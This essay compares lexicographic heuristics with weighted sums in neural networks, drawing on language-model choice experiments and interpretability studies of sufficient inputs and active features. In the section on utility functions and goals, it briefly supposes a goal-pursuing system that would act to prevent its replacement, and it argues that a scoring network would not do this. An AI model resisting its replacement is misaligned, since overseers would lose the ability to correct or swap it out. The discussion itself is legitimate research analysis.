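The non-linear parts of a network make it possible for one input to settle an answer. A unit that replaces negative numbers with zero can act as a veto. Suppose a loan-approval network computes a score s, between 0 and 60, from an applicant's income, savings and other details, and a feature f is 1 if the application contains a forged document and 0 otherwise. A later unit computes

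output = max(0, s − 100f)

If there is no forgery, the output is s, and the network trades off most features against each other, so good savings can make up for a low income. If there is a forgery, the output is zero, whatever the applicant's other features.

Combining features with "and" can do things that neither a weighted sum nor take-the-best can. For example, a program might judge whether a review is positive from the presence of the words "good", "bad" and "not", by giving each word a weight and calling the review positive if the sum is above zero. "Good" needs a positive weight and "bad" a negative one. "Not" then needs a negative weight for "not good" to come out negative, but a positive weight for "not bad" to come out positive, so no set of weights works. Take-the-best also fails, because it assumes that each cue always points in the same direction. A network can handle all four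 cases with one unit that responds only to "not" and "good" together, and another that responds only to "not" and "bad" together.

Attention can also let one input dominate. The softmax function divides the attention weight among the tokens, and the gaps between their scores determine how evenly. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, 99 with the same score and one with a higher score. If the gap is 2, the highest-scoring token gets about 7 per cent of the weight, and the head's output is a blend. If the gap is 10, that token gets 99.6 per cent, and the output comes almost entirely from it. The effect is close to "take the best, ignore the rest", but the network has to score all 100 tokens to find the one that matters, and the other 99 still get a tiny share of the weight.

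The general design of deep networks permits vetoes, sharp attention, and purely adding up the cues. Whether training produces the first two, and how often they decide answers, depends on the particular network.

### The limit for continuous quantities

When attributes are continuous, such as rent or temperature, no choice of weights can fully reproduce a strict lexicographic rule. Suppose someone looking for a flat always takes the cheapest and considers size only if the rents are exactly equal. If flats A and B both cost €900 a month, but A has 80 square metres and B has 30, she chooses A.

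Now suppose a network scores each flat and chooses the one with the higher score. To agree with her, it must score A above B by some amount g. If the landlord then lowers B's rent by even a tiny amount, the lexicographic rule switches to B. But networks usually compute continuous functions, so a small enough rent cut raises B's score by less than g. The network then still chooses A, so it cannot match the rule on every pair.

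Giving the network both flats as input together does not help. Suppose a positive output means choosing A and a negative output means choosing B. The output is positive at equal rents and would have to be negative after any cut in B's rent, however small, which is impossible for a continuous function.

It can come as close as anyone wants, however. Suppose no flat is larger than 200 square metres, and the network computes

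score = size − 1,000 × rent

The score agrees with the lexicographic rule whenever the rents differ by more than 20 cents. With a weight of a million on rent, a difference of more than 0.02 cents would be enough. A larger weight shrinks the range of rent differences that size can overturn but doesn't eliminate it.

If landlords charge whole cents, the obstacle disappears. Two different rents then differ by at least one cent, so any weight above 20,000 per euro makes the score agree with the rule on every pair. Yes/no cues are the extreme case of such discrete inputs, which is why Martignon and Hoffrage's condition can give perfect agreement. A language model receives a rent as a sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so "899.99" and "900.00" are different inputs, and the argument does not rule out very different responses to them. The argument applies more naturally to a robot that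 takes measurements from a sensor, although its computer still rounds each measurement to a limited number of digits.

Strict lexicographic rules poorly describe how people treat continuous cues. Peltola, Jokinen and Kaski (2019), in *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic*, note that two real-valued measurements are practically never equal, so the first cue always decides and the others are never used. Şimşek and Buckmann (2015), in *Learning From Small Samples*, found that in 22 of their 63 data sets, two methods of ordering the cues gave the same accuracy because a continuous cue in first place decided almost every pair.

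Peltola and colleagues' remedy is to give each cue a threshold, so that take-the-best ignores differences too small to matter. When their program learned these thresholds from data, it became considerably better at comparing cars by fuel economy and slightly worse at comparing cities by homelessness and professors by salary.

Thresholds can make preferences circular. Suppose the flat-hunter chooses the cheaper of two flats unless their rents differ by €10 or less, in which case she chooses the larger. She is considering 60 square metres for €900, 70 for €908 and 80 for €916. She prefers the second flat to the first and the third to the second, because the rents are close and the preferred flat is larger. But she prefers the first to the third, because €16 is too big a difference to ignore. A network that scores each flat separately can't reproduce this cycle, since scores always produce a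 ranking, but one that takes two flats at a time as input could.

### Utility functions and goals

In economics, a utility function represents a person's preferences if it assigns a number to every option and the person always prefers the option with the higher number. A weighted sum is a utility function for anyone who uses the weighted-additive rule, because they choose the option with the largest total. Take-the-best also has a utility function if the cues are yes/no and always used in the same order, since weights like 8, 4, 2 and 1 reproduce its choices.

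No utility function, not even a discontinuous one, can represent the strict lexicographic rule for two continuous attributes, as the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1954. To see why, suppose that someone always prefers more of x and uses y only to break ties, and that a utility function u(x, y) represents her preferences.

1. For any value of x, she prefers (x, 1) to (x, 0), so u(x, 1) is larger than u(x, 0). Between any two different numbers there is a fraction, so pick one between these two and assign it to x.
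2. If x′ is larger than x, she prefers (x′, 0) to (x, 1), so all the numbers between u(x′, 0) and u(x′, 1) are larger than all those between u(x, 0) and u(x, 1). The fraction for x′ is therefore larger than the fraction for x.
3. So every value of x gets a fraction of its own. But there are more real numbers than fractions, because fractions can be put in a numbered list and real numbers can't. The utility function therefore cannot exist.

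This makes it harder to argue that learned policies are not maximizers because they are heuristics. The rule with no utility function is an idealised version of take-the-best, and networks that score options one by one can't follow it exactly. The objection that networks aren't heuristic because they compute weighted sums makes them look more like maximizers on this formal definition, since a weighted sum is the textbook example of a utility function.

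The formal definition of a maximizer is easy to satisfy, though. Any fixed pattern of behaviour maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the system does in each situation and 0 to everything else. With such a function, a thermostat and a stone lying still are both perfect maximizers. A language model with a program that always picks the most likely token maximizes the logit at every step because the program picks tokens that way, and the model need not have any goal for what happens in the world as a result.

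A system that pursues a goal chooses actions for their expected effects, and when one route to the goal is blocked, it looks for another. The loan-approval network has a utility function over applications, since it gives each one a score, but that doesn't mean it would try to obtain more high-scoring applications or prevent the bank from replacing it. To do that, it would have to choose based on the effects of its actions as well as the application it is scoring.

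A system can pursue goals without a utility function. A delivery robot could choose the route with the least risk to pedestrians and, among equally safe routes, the fastest. If risk and time are continuous, Debreu's argument shows that no utility function represents the robot's preferences. It could still plan its route and find a detour when a road is closed.

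## How language models weigh attributes when they choose

A network's design allows it to make one-reason choices or to trade attributes off against each other, so researchers have to find out by experiment which a given language model does. In one method, they treat the model like a participant in a psychology experiment. They describe two options by a few attributes, which serve as cues, ask the model to choose, and infer from many choices which rule it seems to follow. These experiments show how a model trades off the attributes in its prompt, but they give only indirect evidence about the thousands of features it computes from the prompt.

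### Telling rules apart by their predictions

To find out which rule a person uses, psychologists need pairs of options on which the rules disagree. Pair 1 in the table below is the example from the first section, with cue weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Cue 1 favours option A, and the other three cues favour B. In pair 2, only cues 3 and 4 favour B, and cue 2 favours neither option.

| Rule | Choice in pair 1 | Choice in pair 2 |
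|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | A | A |
| Tallying | B (3 cues against 1) | B (2 cues against 1) |
| Weighted-additive | B (6 against 4) | A (4 against 3) |

People make slips, so the psychologist shows each pair several times. Suppose someone chooses A nine times out of ten in pair 1 and eight times out of ten in pair 2. Take-the-best then mispredicts 3 of her 20 choices, the weighted-additive rule 11 and tallying 17. In 2003, Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer turned this comparison into a statistical method. They assumed that a person who follows a rule slips at a constant rate, and compared how probable her choices would be under each rule.

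The method works only if the psychologist fixes the weights in advance, since with steep enough weights the weighted sum would favour A in both pairs too. In *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, language-model agents proposed theories of human choice and tested them on 250 people who chose between products using expert ratings. The best theory was a weighted sum with flexible weights, each equal to the cue's validity raised to a power that varies from person to person.

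Suppose the validities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. A power of 0 makes all the weights equal, which gives tallying, and a power of 1 leaves the validities as they are. A power of 5 gives weights of about 0.59, 0.33, 0.17 and 0.08, which are just steep enough to be noncompensatory, so the person chooses as take-the-best would. In an older experiment with these validities, the theory predicted how often people chose each option with a mean squared error of 0.038, against 0.054 for the weighted-additive rule, 0.076 for take-the-best and 0.078 for tallying. In people, then, the three rules may be a single rule with different powers.

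### Choices with a real trade-off

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, similarly fitted weights to language models' choices. Each option had four attributes, each rated low, medium or high. In the drugs version, these were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the prompt told the model to choose the drug that would most improve patients' outcomes over five years. The other two versions used public policies and software. The researchers kept only pairs in which each option was better on at least one attribute, which makes the test much harder than most real data sets, where one option often dominates.

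They tested four models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B), all small by current standards. Each model ran in two settings, one with more written reasoning before the answer ("thinking") and one with little or none. They used 400 problems to fit the weights and 100 to test them. Each problem appeared in four versions, which changed the order of the attributes and swapped the labels A and B, and each model answered every version three times.

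For each model, setting and theme, Freedman and Toni fitted the formula

score = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

d₁ is the number of levels by which A beats B on the first attribute, from −2 to 2, and β₁ is that attribute's weight. β₀ measures any general preference for the option labelled A. A standard function turns the score into a probability of choosing A.

The fitted formula predicted 80.4 per cent of the models' choices on the test problems, compared with 69.2 per cent for a weighted sum with equal weights and 63.4 per cent for tallying, which counts the attributes on which each option is better. The fitted formula's accuracy ranged from 64.6 per cent for Ministral in thinking mode on software to 89.0 per cent for GPT-5-mini in thinking mode on policies. On a different problem, in which two of the models chose a cyber-security plan for a hospital based on six attributes, the formula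 predicted 84.7 and 89.0 per cent of their choices.

Some of the remaining errors arise because the models' own answers are inconsistent. Two answers picked at random from a model's twelve to the same problem name the same option only 73 per cent of the time on average. Any rule that ignores wording and order makes a single prediction per problem, so it could match at most about 86 per cent of such answers. Tallying does badly partly because it ties in 36 per cent of all possible trade-off pairs, and Freedman and Toni's version then always predicts A, which amounts to a guess.

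The fitted formula therefore beats two rules that treat all attributes alike, but the paper does not test take-the-best or any other lexicographic rule. The fitted weights partly make up for this gap, because they should have dropped steeply from one attribute to the next if a model had chosen lexicographically.

Freedman and Toni publish the relative weights for two of their 24 combinations of model, setting and theme, but they don't check the noncompensatory condition. On policies, Qwen without thinking puts 39.9 per cent of the total weight on effectiveness, 22.3 on compliance, 21.6 on safety and 16.2 on ease of implementation. On software, the shares for Ministral without thinking are 38.4, 28.2, 19.5 and 13.9 per cent. In both cases the largest weight is smaller than the other three together, so the weights are compensatory. The condition is stricter for graded attributes, because a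 one-level lead on the strongest attribute may have to outweigh two-level deficits elsewhere. With the Qwen weights, a policy one level better on effectiveness and two levels worse on compliance loses, because its deficit of 44.6 exceeds its lead of 39.9.

These weights lead to choices that differ noticeably from those of take-the-best. Across the 2,025 possible pairs of options with a real trade-off, a weighted sum using the Qwen weights and the rule "decide by the most important attribute that differs" choose differently in 387, or 19 per cent. In Şimşek's yes/no data sets, where dominance was common, the corresponding figure was only about 4 per cent. A direct comparison with take-the-best on these choices would be easy to run and should give a clear answer.

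### Removing one attribute at a time

Freedman and Toni also tested their weights by deleting an attribute from the prompt, or setting it to "medium" for both options, and checking whether the model's choice changed. If the weights are right, doing this to a heavily weighted attribute should change more choices than doing it to a lightly weighted one.

GPT-5-mini without thinking gave efficacy the most weight when choosing between drugs, followed by safety, durability and adherence, and changing the attributes with more weight generally disrupted its choices more. Setting effectiveness to "medium" for both policies changed 46 per cent of Qwen's choices, and doing the same with reliability changed 38 per cent of Ministral's software choices. Ranking the four attributes by weight gave the same order as ranking them by disruption for Ministral, and a similar order for Qwen.

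The same experiment is a test of take-the-best, though the researchers don't use it as one. In every problem the options differed on at least two attributes, so the least important attribute was never the first on which they differed. A model that strictly followed take-the-best would make the same choice with or without that attribute. Yet neutralising it accounted for 16 per cent of the total disruption for Qwen and 13 per cent for Ministral. Some of this is probably noise, since the models often answer the same question differently, and a fair test would subtract the changes that occur when the options stay the same. Together with the fitted weights, though, the result suggests that weak attributes influence the models' choices.

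### The reason a model names

In each answer, the model also had to name the most important attribute for its choice, for example "A. Safety." Freedman and Toni compared this attribute with the one that contributed most to the choice according to the fitted formula. An attribute's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the options on that attribute. If efficacy has a weight of 0.9 and A leads by one level, efficacy contributes 0.9. If safety has a weight of 0.5 and A leads by two levels, safety contributes 1.0 and counts as the main driver, despite its smaller weight.

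The two agreed in 61.0 per cent of cases. Agreement ranged from 36.8 per cent for GPT-5-nano without thinking on software to 85.2 per cent for GPT-5-mini with thinking on policies. It was similar, at 61.3 per cent, when the models rated each attribute's importance in a separate conversation. The models weren't naming attributes at random, however. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named that attribute in at most 0.3 per cent of cases.

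Many of the disagreements between the model's stated reason and the main driver occurred when the two largest contributions were similar. The stated reason differed from the main driver in 42.0 per cent of cases in the quarter where those contributions were closest, and in 11.0 per cent in the quarter where the gap was widest. When two attributes contribute almost equally, neither is clearly the main reason, so the model can hardly be wrong to name either.

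In 314 cases from the three model and theme combinations with removed attributes, the stated reason differed from the main driver. Deleting the main driver changed the model's choice in 59.2 per cent of these cases, and deleting the stated reason changed it in 36.0 per cent. So the formula was better than the model at identifying what mattered. The prompt demanded a single reason, so an answer such as "I recommend this drug because of its safety" is weak evidence about whether the model decided by one cue, as take-the-best does, or by several.

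### Prices, pain and shopping trips

Other studies use attributes that vary more finely. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked 12 models to choose between a standard product and a better but more expensive one, in 140,000 trials. The models included GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash as well as smaller open ones. Doubling the price of the premium product relative to the standard one reduced the share of premium choices by 15 percentage points on average. Doubling its relative quality, as scored by another model, increased the share by 44 points. In all ten models for which the researchers could measure these effects, higher prices made the premium product less popular and higher quality made it more popular.

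This rules out strict take-the-best. A shopper who looked at quality first would always buy the premium product, and one who looked at price first would never buy it, whatever the size of the differences. A lexicographic rule with thresholds is still possible. For example, a shopper could buy the cheaper product if the price gap is large, otherwise the better one if the quality gap is large, and otherwise the cheaper one. Her choices would depend on both price and quality but change in sudden steps, which the researchers' smooth fitted curves could hide.

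The researchers also varied the context by describing the purchase in some prompts as a treat or an upgrade, and in others as a routine replacement. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the purchase sounded like a treat. According to the theory of human choice that the study tested, people in the mood for a treat choose this way because they give more weight to quality and less to price. Only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and context showed both changes in weight, and 12 per cent showed the opposite of both.

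In seven open models, the context moved the gap between the logits of the two answers most when the model had no clear favourite. A fixed bonus for the premium product would move the gap by the same amount every time, so the context did not act like one either. Even if a weighted sum describes a model's choices in one setting, its weights may not apply in another, and the context may have an effect that no change to a simple sum captures.

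A model may refuse some trade-offs at any price. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) offered six models between €0.10 and €1,000 to put up with inconveniences such as waiting or pain, and estimated the price at which each model would accept half the time. When the pain was half of what the person could tolerate, Llama, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude started to accept at €1 to €5, and GPT-4o wanted almost €150. Mixtral refused every offer. Its choice might be noncompensatory, meaning that no amount of money would make up for the pain, but its price might also have been above €1,000, or its training might have taught it to turn down anything that involves pain. A few refusals at the top of a price range are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

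### Averages that hide the rule

Political scientists often study trade-offs with conjoint experiments, in which people choose between two profiles, for example of immigrants applying for admission, whose attributes vary at random. Researchers usually report the average effect of each attribute on the choice. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) repeated six published studies with language models in place of people. Each model played the original participants one at a time, given the participant's demographic details and the profiles that participant had seen.

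All five models chose each attribute level about as often as the human participants did. No model matched individual participants' choices closely enough to pass the researchers' threshold in any study where they could check. For whole profiles, some models in some studies chose combinations of attributes much as people did, but others did not. The researchers give the example of a model that gets the average preference for highly skilled immigrants right but misses how people trade off skill against country of origin.

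Matching individuals is a demanding test, because age, education and party loyalty don't determine what someone thinks about an immigrant. The models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were also fairly old, because the researchers wanted affordable ones that answer without long reasoning. The study compared models with people, which doesn't by itself show which rule either used.

Average effects are poor evidence about decision rules. Suppose that half the participants in an experiment consider only skill and the other half only country of origin. Nobody trades one attribute off against the other, but the average effects of skill and origin can be the same as if everyone weighed both equally. Researchers can tell the two cases apart only by looking at which combinations each person accepts.

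### Preferences that fit a utility function

In a 2025 paper on what they call utility engineering, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave language models pairs of outcomes rather than attributes, asked which outcome they preferred, and fitted a utility function to the answers. They reported that larger models had more coherent preferences, which such a function fitted better, and argued that value systems emerge as models become more capable.

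Even if this is right, it doesn't settle whether models weigh attributes or decide by one of them. A utility function exists for any consistent ranking of a finite list of outcomes, including one that take-the-best produces. Coherence is therefore as compatible with deciding by one attribute as it is with premise 2 of the objection to calling networks heuristic.

The method has other weaknesses. When a model must answer A or B, the researcher has to infer indifference from inconsistent answers. The answers may also depend on which option comes first, a problem that *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) notes in studies of models that judge pairs. Context can also change the choice. Sun and colleagues placed eight example purchases before a neutral question about a new product. When all eight sounded like treats rather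 than routine purchases, the share of premium choices rose from 49 to 74 per cent. The products had not changed, so a single number per product could not predict both results.

Sonia Murthy and colleagues (2026) used a cognitive model of polite speech to study a different trade-off, between being informative and being kind. This cognitive model assumes that a speaker adds up these aims with different weights. The weights can show which aim counts for more in a language model's replies, but not whether the language model adds the aims up, because the researchers assumed that it does.

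### Why a good fit does not reveal the process

The psychologist Paul Hoffman made this point about human experts in 1960. He fitted weighted sums to clinicians' judgments and warned that a formula could predict a judgment without describing how the clinician reached it. He called such formulas "paramorphic", a term from mineralogy. Minerals such as calcite and aragonite have the same chemical composition but different crystal structures, so chemical analysis alone can't distinguish them.

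A weighted sum can describe a person's choices even when she uses only one attribute for each choice. Suppose she chooses between options that differ on four attributes. Each time, she picks one attribute at random, with chances of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, and takes the option that is better on it. Her probability of choosing an option is then exactly the sum of the chances of the attributes that favour it. If A is better on the first attribute and B on the other three, she chooses A 40 per cent of the time and B 60 per cent. A researcher who fitted a weighted sum to many of her choices would find that the three weaker attributes together outweigh the strongest, even though she never combined attributes in any single choice.

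A language model can't follow this rule exactly, because a forward pass contains no random draw. But the deciding attribute could depend on the order in which the prompt lists the attributes, or on the reasoning a thinking model writes, which does involve chance. Freedman and Toni's formula averages over both. The person in the example also ignores how big the differences are, whereas the models in Sun and colleagues' study responded to the size of the price and quality gaps. To reproduce that, the rule would have to make an attribute more likely to be picked as its gap grows.

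Freedman and Toni compared their weighted sum with two more flexible formulas. One had separate weights for one-level and two-level differences. The other estimated the choice separately for each combination of differences, so it could in principle have captured a lexicographic rule or any other pattern, although it relied on the additive estimate where data were scarce. The two formulas predicted 80.5 and 80.6 per cent of choices, hardly more than the weighted sum's 80.4. So a plain weighted sum summarises these choices about as well as anything the data can support, but this doesn't show how the model makes them.

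In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) found that two theories describing very different processes both fit the choices of Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on human choices from 160 experiments. A program revised its theories of Centaur's choices while designing 50 experiments in which the model chose between two products with up to five graded cues. The program started with take-the-best and tallying and ended with these two theories, which fit much better than either heuristic.

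In one theory, the chooser looks up cues in order of validity and may stop at a cue where the difference is relatively large. If no cue stops the search, she adds up all the cues, weighted by validity. In the other theory, she adds up all the differences without searching or stopping, but shrinks the small ones when one cue shows a very large difference, so that a single big advantage can dominate. In tests on ten experiments with people, the two theories had mean squared errors of 0.021 and 0.034, respectively, compared with 0.110 for take-the-best and 0.161 for tallying.

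Centaur was trained to imitate people, so it may not be typical of language models. But its results show that a model's choices can be best described as partly lexicographic and partly compensatory, a possibility that Freedman and Toni's comparison left out. The program that ran the experiments had no access to Centaur's internals, so the experiments could not show whether anything like searching or stopping happens there. Sun and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their own results, and think researchers will probably need to measure or change a model's internal representations to find out how it reaches its choices.

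## How much information a network uses for one answer

Choice experiments show how a model trades off a few attributes in its prompt, but not how much other information the network used to reach its answer. The nearest equivalent to the number of cues a person looks up is the amount of information a trained network uses to produce one answer. This amount measures the network's frugality at the time of use.

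A researcher could count the parts of the input that the network uses (such as words or pixels), the features active inside it, or the weights used in the arithmetic. The same network can look frugal by one count but not by another.

### Access, influence and sufficiency

Suppose a lawyer pastes a 20-page contract into a chatbot and asks what year the parties signed it. The network processes every token in the contract, and nearly every token influences the result a little. Deleting a comma on page 12, for example, would probably change the logit of "2019" slightly. Far fewer words could change the answer itself. One sentence, "Signed on 4 March 2019", would probably be sufficient on its own for the model to give the same year.

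For someone who follows take-the-best, these counts are the same. If she stops at the second cue, she has seen two cues, only those two can influence her choice, and they are sufficient for it. For the chatbot, the counts range from one sentence to 20 pages. A standard network is never frugal in the information it accesses, because it processes the whole input whatever the question. Claims that networks decide on very little information usually rely on sufficiency, which gives the smallest count.

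### Shrinking the input

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, measured how many words a network needs by deleting the others. They defined the importance of a word as

importance = confidence with all the words − confidence without this word

where confidence is the probability the network gives to its original answer. Their program deleted the least important word, recalculated the importance of the rest, and continued for as long as the answer stayed the same. It also tried several orders of deletion to find the shortest version.

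Questions and sentences could be cut to about two words on average without changing the network's answer. In a reading test, where the network had to find the answer to a question in a paragraph, it needed an average of 2.27 words of the question. It needed 1.50 words of the second sentence in a task about whether one sentence follows from another, and 2.30 words of the question in a task about photographs. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to "did", the network still gave the correct answer, "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

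People did much worse with the shortened questions. Their score on the reading test fell from 81 to 32, and their accuracy on the photographs fell from 76 to 41 per cent. When shown a shortened input next to one with words deleted at random, people preferred each about equally often.

The two-word average doesn't measure all the information the reading network used per answer, because the program shortened only the question. The network still had the whole paragraph, and a short paragraph may contain only one thing that anyone would ask about. Feng and colleagues attribute the short questions to overconfidence, since nobody had trained the networks to be unsure about fragments. When they trained the networks further to be uncertain about fragments, the average length of the shortened question more than doubled, from 2.27 to 4.97 words, while accuracy on the reading test hardly changed (77.4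 per cent before, 78.0 after). The networks were also small by today's standards, so we can infer little about current chatbots from the exact lengths.

In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) formally defined sufficiency. They hide part of an input by replacing it with an average value, which should carry little information. A set of words or pixels is a sufficient input subset if the network's confidence stays above a chosen threshold when everything else is hidden, and if every word or pixel in the set is needed to keep it there. Their program finds one such set, hides it, and looks for another in what remains.

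An input can contain several groups of words that are each enough for a network to reach its answer. In one beer review, a program found three separate groups, each enough on its own for the network to predict a high rating for aroma. The network still predicted a high rating after the program hid the first group, and again after it hid the second as well. A researcher who deleted only one group at a time could conclude that none of them mattered. A person using take-the-best would have stopped after the first group, whereas this network processed all three.

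Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, kept 5 per cent of the pixels (about 51 of 1,024) in each picture from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny labelled photographs. One of their networks classified 94.8 per cent of these fragments correctly, compared with 95.2 per cent of the full pictures. Four people who saw such fragments classified 19.2 per cent correctly. On ImageNet, where the photographs are larger, a network needed on average 9 per cent of the image to reach 90 per cent confidence, and often the object itself was not in that part. For a photograph of a pizza, the sufficient pixels were mainly on the edge of the plate and the table.

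To choose the 51 pixels, the program first ran the network on the whole picture and then on many partly hidden versions. The number therefore measures how few pixels a thorough search can leave afterwards. A person who looks up two cues doesn't need to see the others first to find out which two are enough.

Later work has tried to make such searches more reliable. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, point out that finding the smallest sufficient subset takes so much computation that practical methods return worse ones. These methods also feed the network inputs unlike its training data, which can make it behave oddly. Bassan et al. instead train the network to output a short sufficient subset with each answer, and report that this produces short subsets much more efficiently, with about the same accuracy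 on the main task.

### Why a sufficient cue may not be the only one that counts

A single cue can pass a sufficiency test in a plain weighted sum. The unit from the first section has weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and receives +1 for each cue that favours A and −1 for each cue that favours B. If all four cues favour A, the sum is 10. Hiding cues 2, 3 and 4 by setting them to zero leaves a sum of 4, which still favours A, so cue 1 is sufficient.

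By this test the weighted-additive rule looks as frugal as take-the-best. But the unit added up all four cues. The test only hid cues 2, 3 and 4, and if they had favoured B, the sum would have been −2 and the unit would have chosen B. Carter, Mueller and colleagues prove more generally that, for any weighted sum, their procedure returns the cues with the largest contributions, however many smaller contributions the network also added.

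One of Feng and colleagues' examples shows the same gap. A paragraph reported that two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practised at San Jose State and Stanford respectively. The question was where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. "Broncos" was the first word the program deleted, and the network still answered "Stanford University", with slightly more confidence. The researchers conclude that the model neglected the word. Perhaps it did, but Stanford may also have been its default answer for this paragraph, which it would have changed if the question had named the Panthers. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers", rather than deleting it, would test this.

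*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition that accounts for contrary cues. A subset of inputs is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the same prediction however the other inputs change within a set limit. If all four cues favour A, for example, the limit might allow any of them to switch sides.

| Weights | Cue 1 fixed, others hidden | Cue 1 fixed, others switched to B | Cues needed for a guarantee |
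|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4, so A | 4 − 6 = −2, so B | 2 |
| 8, 4, 2, 1 | 8, so A | 8 − 7 = 1, so A | 1 |

The looser test gives one cue in both rows, while the stricter one separates the compensatory weights from the noncompensatory ones. The stricter test would therefore be a better basis for calling a network's answers one-reason decisions. It still doesn't measure the arithmetic, since both units multiply and add four numbers. The result also depends on how far the other inputs may change. If they may change only slightly, a tiny subset can be sufficient because slight changes rarely alter any answer. The whole input is always sufficient, so only small subsets are informative.

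Training can also make a network depend on a few cues and leave other useful ones unused. Carter, Jain and colleagues cite a cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which dermatologists had placed in the photographs when they already suspected cancer. Yes/no classifiers are usually trained by changing each weight in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives to the right answer. If the ruler alone brings p to 0.99, this factor is a fiftieth of what it was at 0.5, and the network may never learn much about the shape of a mole. Something similar seems to happen in the CIFAR-10 experiments. Fragments that one network classified with 94.8 per cent accuracy were classified with only 25.8 per cent accuracy by a second network of the same design, yet new networks trained on such fragments reached 95.0 per cent. Carter and colleagues infer that the pictures contain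 many predictive patterns and that each network relies on only some of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the program chose the pixels to support the first network's answer, and their positions may have revealed that answer to the networks trained later.

### How many features are active

Counting features inside a network is harder than counting words, because individual units tend to respond to mixtures of unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second, smaller network, often called a sparse dictionary, to express a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a very long list. Many of these features correspond to something a person can name, such as a city or a word at the start of an acronym.

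*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes dictionaries of up to 30 million features for the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. About a hundred features were active at each token. In dictionaries for an older model, Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 were active on average. If the counts for Haiku are right, a language model uses about one in 300,000 of its available features at each token.

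However, training a dictionary includes a penalty for active features, and Ameisen and colleagues set it to get a number in the low hundreds because that gave readable results. A weaker penalty would have made more features active in the same model. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) also warns that a badly chosen number of active features leads the dictionary to learn incorrect features. The count of "about a hundred" therefore depends partly on the penalty the researchers chose, whereas a psychologist can observe how many cues a person looks up.

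The totals for a whole prompt are much larger. At a hundred features per token, a prompt of 50 tokens has about 5,000 active features. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used public dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, to compare the features active on a prompt with those active on an altered version of it. Between 10,700 and 31,100 features differed per example. The dictionaries also left part of the activity's variance unexplained, from 6 per cent at the first layer to 53 per cent at layer 22.

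Most active features probably matter little for any one answer. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the features, input tokens and possible outputs affect one another on a single prompt. For example, given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continued with "DAG". In the graph, the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features that promote the right letter in the right place, and these lead to a feature that promotes the output "DAG".

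A full graph can have millions of connections, so a program prunes it to the nodes with the most influence on the output. The default setting usually removes about nine nodes in ten and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. For another acronym, the researchers pruned one graph to four sizes. The completeness score estimates how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for, on a scale from 0 to 1.

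| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The top 27 nodes account for more than half of the influence, and the next 209 together add only 0.29. Influence is concentrated, as it would be in a weighted sum whose weights fall off steeply. In take-the-best, cues after the deciding one add nothing, but the table shows no such cutoff. The graph also can't show whether one feature would prevail over others that point the other way. The method treats each feature's activity on the given prompt as a sum of inputs, apart from a threshold, so the result looks additive by design.

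Some of what decides an answer is also missing from these graphs:

- They take the attention pattern as given. When the model correctly chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature for the label "(B)" and didn't explain how the model had picked out 1945.
- They contain error nodes for activity that the dictionary failed to reproduce. In a small research model, the version with dictionary features in place of ordinary units gave the same next token as the original for only half of the test prompts, from which the researchers had removed the easiest.
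- They show only active features, although an inactive one can be decisive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, one has to explain why the "can't answer" features are off.

Inactive features matter for any comparison with take-the-best. Psychologists count a cue as looked up even when the answer is negative, as when a person learns that a city is not a state capital. Counting only a network's active features leaves out the equivalent of these negative answers.

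### Small circuits in networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. This left only about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit, a set of units and connections that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average activity.

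One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer produces one signal that detects an opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it sets the prediction. This is about as close to a one-reason decision as anyone has found in a language model's circuits, since the kind of opening mark determines the answer.

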